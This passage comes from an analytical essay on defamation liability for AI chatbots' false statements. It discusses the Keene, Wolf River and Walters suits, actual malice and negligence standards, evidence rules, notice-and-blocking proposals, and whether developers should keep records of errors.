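In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin, of the federal court in Chicago, allowed part of the case to go ahead. He treated Keene as a limited public figure, someone prominent only in connection with a particular subject, so Keene has to prove actual malice. Google argued that its Overviews were not statements of fact because a disclaimer warned of mistakes. Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports the same argument from a January brief, apparently in this case. The judge found that the two sides disputed whether any disclaimer had appeared. Keene filed the amended complaint on 14 October, and Google had not answered it when Bot Mutiny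 reported on it the next day.

If Keene's account is accurate, Google knew of the life-sentence claim a year before it reappeared. His complaints would then count against Google whether or not anyone entered them in a register. They would be weaker evidence that Google knew about the drug and gun claims, which differ in substance and which Keene disputes on narrower grounds, denying in his complaint that he sold guns or was a "kingpin".

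Google could reply that it had repaired the error in 2025 and reasonably believed it was gone. To support that defence, it would need evidence of the repair and of later tests in which the error did not appear. An error record contains this evidence. Without it, the court would have Keene's complaints, his screenshots and, if he can prove it, an apology.

### Wolf River and the duty to take care

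Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar installer, is suing Google over a statement in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general was suing the company. According to *Lawsuit Tests Defamation Law's Application to AI Hallucinations* in Today's General Counsel, the pages Google cited mentioned lawsuits in the solar industry, but Wolf River was not a defendant in them. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024 and that former customers said they had cancelled because of what they read on Google. The company sued in March 2025.

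Unlike Walters, Wolf River cites specific losses. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the company's allegation that one customer gave up a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the claim was false. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed the deadline, and in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota state court. No court appears to have ruled on the merits since.

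Wolf River is probably not a public figure, so it only has to prove negligence. This undermines the advice not to keep records, because a developer can be negligent by failing to find out what a reasonable developer would have known. Wolf River could try to provide evidence that Walters lacked, such as proof that software could easily have checked whether the cited pages named the company as a defendant. Google could respond with records of its own tests.

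A record can still increase the damages a negligent developer has to pay. When a false statement concerns a matter of public interest, even a private person must prove actual malice to receive punitive damages, which punish the defendant, or presumed damages, which need no proof of loss. If Keller sued over Model 2.0, the clean test of Model 1.1 would help the developer show that it had taken care. But if the developer had ignored a warning in September, the record of that warning could help Keller prove actual malice and win a larger award.

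### What a developer gains by not knowing

Serious complaints usually leave a written trail even if the developer keeps no record. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that Walters could not recover punitive damages because Georgia law required him to ask for a correction first. Many other states have retraction laws, so a well-advised person will write to the developer before suing. Keller would have her own copy of the web form and the chat. The Volokh Conspiracy describes suits by Sergii Grybniak, who says Google and X kept producing the fraud claims after he told both companies about them.

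A developer can legally remain ignorant of errors up to a point. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court held that a publisher is reckless only if it had serious doubts about a statement's truth, and that failing to investigate doesn't prove such doubts. But in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), it upheld a verdict against an Ohio newspaper that had accused a candidate for judge of misconduct. The paper had not interviewed the one witness who could have settled the matter, and its editor had not listened to a recording the candidate supplied. The Court held that deliberately avoiding the truth, unlike simply failing to investigate, can help prove actual malice.

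A developer that never thought to test its model for false claims about Keller would be closer to the first case, while one that received her criminal record certificate and told its staff not to open it, to avoid learning what it said, would be closer to the second. A policy against recording errors would also be hard to defend to a jury, especially if it was in writing. Adams lists other conduct that courts have accepted as evidence of actual malice, including refusing to acknowledge a suspected error and refusing to retract a false statement.

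Keeping records can also reduce the number of errors that return, which the cautious lawyer's argument leaves out. A developer's expected liability is roughly the number of recurrences that harm someone, multiplied by the chance that the person can prove fault and by the average award. Suppose that without records 40 harmful errors return and each victim has a 10% chance of proving fault. The developer can then expect to lose four cases. If records cut the recurrences to ten but raise the chance of proof to 30%, it can expect to lose three. If they cut the recurrences only to 20, with the same 30% chance of proof, it can expect to lose six.

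These figures are invented, but they illustrate that keeping records lowers a developer's legal risk only if it reduces recurrences by a larger factor than it raises the chance that a victim can prove negligence. A developer that keeps records but repairs nothing only raises that chance. Acting on the records should reduce recurrences and may also make negligence harder to prove.

The argument is more convincing for errors that nobody outside the company has reported. Suppose a developer tests its new model on 1,000 politicians and finds false criminal accusations against 20 who have never complained. All 20 are public figures, and the test is the only evidence that the developer knew about the errors. If the developer can't fix them all before release, it would have been legally safer without the test, although the politicians would have been no better off.

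### Later repairs and what a plaintiff can see

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence addresses a worry developers may have, that repairing an error amounts to admitting it. If someone takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the injured person can't use that measure to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The reasoning is that people would otherwise hesitate to make things safer.

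In Keller's case, the developer released its repair on 10 March. If she sued in federal court over the answer of 28 January, she could not use the repair to prove that the developer was negligent in January. But the rule covers only measures taken after the injury. If the fraud claim returned in Model 2.0 and caused Keller to lose a client in October, the March repair would have come before that injury. She could then use it to show that the developer knew about the claim and knew of a way to reduce it.

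A court may also admit evidence of a later repair for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the developer denies it. Google complained that Starbuck had not explained how Google could have fixed the problem. A company that goes further and claims a fix was impossible may have to explain any fix it made later.

Rule 407 protects repairs more clearly than it protects related records. Many federal courts have held that it doesn't exclude reports written or tests run after an accident, because these reveal a problem without fixing it. The table of results for Models 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0 would therefore probably be admissible. State courts apply their own rules, most of which resemble the federal one.

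Before a trial, each side can demand documents from the other in a process called discovery. In federal courts, it covers anything that is relevant, not privileged and proportionate to the case, even if it would not be admissible at trial. Someone in Keller's position could ask for her complaint and the replies, the support tickets, any filter containing her name, the test results and the messages in which staff discussed the release. She could also question employees under oath. Without an error record, this search would be slower and more expensive, but the other documents would still exist.

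A person suing the developer might also ask for other people's error records, to show that the developer habitually ignored complaints. Handing over those records could expose private people's information in a lawsuit they know nothing about. A court can order the developer to remove their names or limit who sees the file, which is easier if the developer already stores names and test results separately.

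Involving lawyers protects some documents. An engineer's request for legal advice about Keller's complaint is normally privileged, but the facts it describes are not, and neither is a routine test that the developer runs before every release. Deleting records is riskier than never creating them, because a company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence. In Epic Games's antitrust suit against Google, which Google lost at trial in December 2023, the judge found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chat messages and told the jury it could infer that the missing messages would have hurt Google's case.

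### Notice-and-blocking

Volokh's *Large Libel Models?* (2023) proposes a rule that would make liability depend mainly on notice. Once someone told a company that its AI was producing a specific false statement about them, the company would have to block that statement from future answers. Volokh calls the rule notice-and-blocking because there is no post to take down.

Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* repeats Volokh's view that, under existing law, a company that learns of libellous output and doesn't take "prompt and reasonable steps" to stop it could be liable, even if the plaintiff has to prove a knowing or reckless falsehood. He also argues that private people could recover their proven losses if the company had designed its product negligently, even if nobody had notified it of the error.

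John Goldberg, a leading expert on tort law, has responded mostly favourably to the proposal. In Volokh's *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, he agrees that AI companies are much more exposed to defamation claims than traditional internet platforms are, but considers the prospects for liability "in some ways less grim" than Volokh does.

A more serious objection is that people would use the rule to suppress true statements. Sending a notice takes almost no effort, checking it takes time, and wrongly blocking a true statement would rarely lead to a lawsuit. The client's director in Keller's story, whom a court did convict of fraud, could send the same kind of letter as Keller. A cautious developer would block both claims. A US appeals court described this incentive in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), when it refused to make internet services liable for users' posts after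 notice.

Notices of this kind are often doubtful in copyright disputes. US law protects websites from some copyright claims if they promptly remove material when the copyright owner complains. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a sample from more than 100 million removal requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine. About 4% of the sampled requests targeted material that plainly didn't match the copyrighted work, and another 28% were questionable for other reasons. Most of the requests came from automated systems, so the rate for defamation complaints could be quite different.

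The notice-and-blocking rule would do less harm if it applied only to complaints with evidence the developer could check, such as a court record or proof that a quoted article doesn't exist. The developer should also block the core claim rather than the person's name. It would then need to store the claim, the evidence and the dates. Under this rule, the notice creates the legal risk, and the developer manages that risk by keeping a record of errors.

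Developers could respond by making it harder to notify them of errors, for example by refusing emailed complaints, as Google did in the Munich case. A law would need to specify which addresses are valid for giving notice, so that a company couldn't avoid knowing about an error by ignoring complaints.

### Laws that protect or require error reports

US hospitals had a similar reason to avoid recording mistakes, because patients' lawyers could use the records against them. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send reports of errors to approved outside organisations for analysis. Patients' lawyers generally can't obtain these reports or use them in court, but the Act doesn't protect original medical records, even if a hospital attaches them to a report.

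The health department's inspector general surveyed hospitals about the scheme in 2019. More than half of general hospitals were working with one of these organisations, and 80% of those said the feedback had helped them prevent future errors. This is the hospitals' opinion, not a measured fall in injuries.

More direct evidence comes from hospitals that admit mistakes. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient visits and other contacts. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling in the rest of Michigan, so the programme may explain only part of the change. But admitting errors clearly didn't cause a large increase in lawsuits.

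A similar privilege for AI developers could cover tests they run voluntarily and share with an independent body. It should exclude complaints, replies and the chatbot's answers, so that Keller could still prove what the developer had been told. But she would be unable to use the test results for Model 2.0, which might be the best evidence of how many people read the false claim.

US law requires car makers to tell the regulator within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect. A company can delay this duty by not reaching a conclusion. General Motors did not begin recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch until 2014, about a decade after some employees first learned of the problem. The switch could turn off the engine while the car was moving and disable the airbags, and the company's compensation fund accepted 124 claims for deaths.

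General Motors commissioned the lawyer Anton Valukas to investigate its handling of faulty ignition switches. He found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. The lack of notes may have kept some evidence out of court, but it also made it harder for staff to connect the crashes with the switch. The company paid $35 million for reporting the defect late and $900 million to settle a criminal case.

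Since the early 2000s, car makers have also had to report figures on deaths, injuries, warranty claims and complaints to the regulator at regular intervals, whether or not they accept that a defect exists. The regulator had such data on the General Motors cars but missed the pattern, and in 2015 the transport department's inspector general blamed weaknesses in how the regulator collected and analysed data. A reporting law for AI should therefore require counts of complaints and test results, as well as errors the developer admits. The regulator would also need enough staff to read them.

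### Costs, insurers and people who can't sue

The computing cost of testing is small for a large developer. If each answer and its grading cost one cent, the 1.5 million answers needed to test 5,000 records would cost $15,000 per release. People's time costs more. If checking the evidence and writing each record takes two hours, 5,000 records would take one person more than five years. But lawsuits are expensive too. OpenAI won the Walters case, but it had at least six lawyers from three firms on its side, according to Eric Goldman's blog.

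Business customers also have reasons to want the tests. AEI notes that a newspaper that repeats a chatbot's false claim is easier to sue than the chatbot's developer. An employer or bank that relies on such a claim may also make a serious mistake. Before signing a contract, these customers could ask for persistence rates that don't include any names.

An insurer might charge less to a developer that tests every release for errors. But standard US liability policies exclude libel that the policyholder published knowing it was false, so a developer with a record of an error it ignored could lose both the lawsuit and its insurance cover. An insurer that wants developers to find their errors would have to promise not to hold honest test results against those that act on them promptly.

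None of this gives a developer much reason to worry about people who can't sue. Wolf River could point to a cancelled contract, but someone who loses a job because an employer privately asked a chatbot about them may never find out why. Even if they did, the lost wages might not cover a lawyer's fees. If a developer kept records only to reduce its legal risk, it would prioritise celebrities and companies, and Keller's record would rank near the bottom.

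### Where the argument holds

| Legal rule | Does not knowing protect the developer? | Effect of keeping a record |
|---|---|---|
| Actual malice, no complaint received | Largely | Raises the risk if the developer finds an error and doesn't repair it |
| Actual malice, after a written complaint | Much less | Helps a developer that acted on the complaint, and hurts one that ignored it |
| Negligence | No, if a reasonable developer would have known | Usually helps, but can increase damages if the developer ignored the error |
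| Notice-and-blocking, if adopted | No, once notice arrives | Needed in order to comply |
| German orders to stop repeating a claim | No, because they don't require fault | Can help the developer avoid a fine for a later repeat |
| A duty to prevent return, as in US credit reporting | No | Needed in order to comply |

The advice not to keep records therefore holds mainly for a developer in the US that looks for errors about public figures before anyone complains. It does not hold in Munich, where Google lost most of the case and had to pay 80% of the costs, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. It also does not hold when the error is about a private person like Keller who has sent in a certificate, provided the developer acts on what it records.

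Legislators could remove most of the remaining incentive to avoid keeping records by creating a limited privilege for tests that a developer starts itself. The privilege should lapse for any serious error that the developer finds but does not fix within a set period, such as 30 days. Otherwise, a company could keep a complete, confidential list of the people its product defames and do nothing about it.
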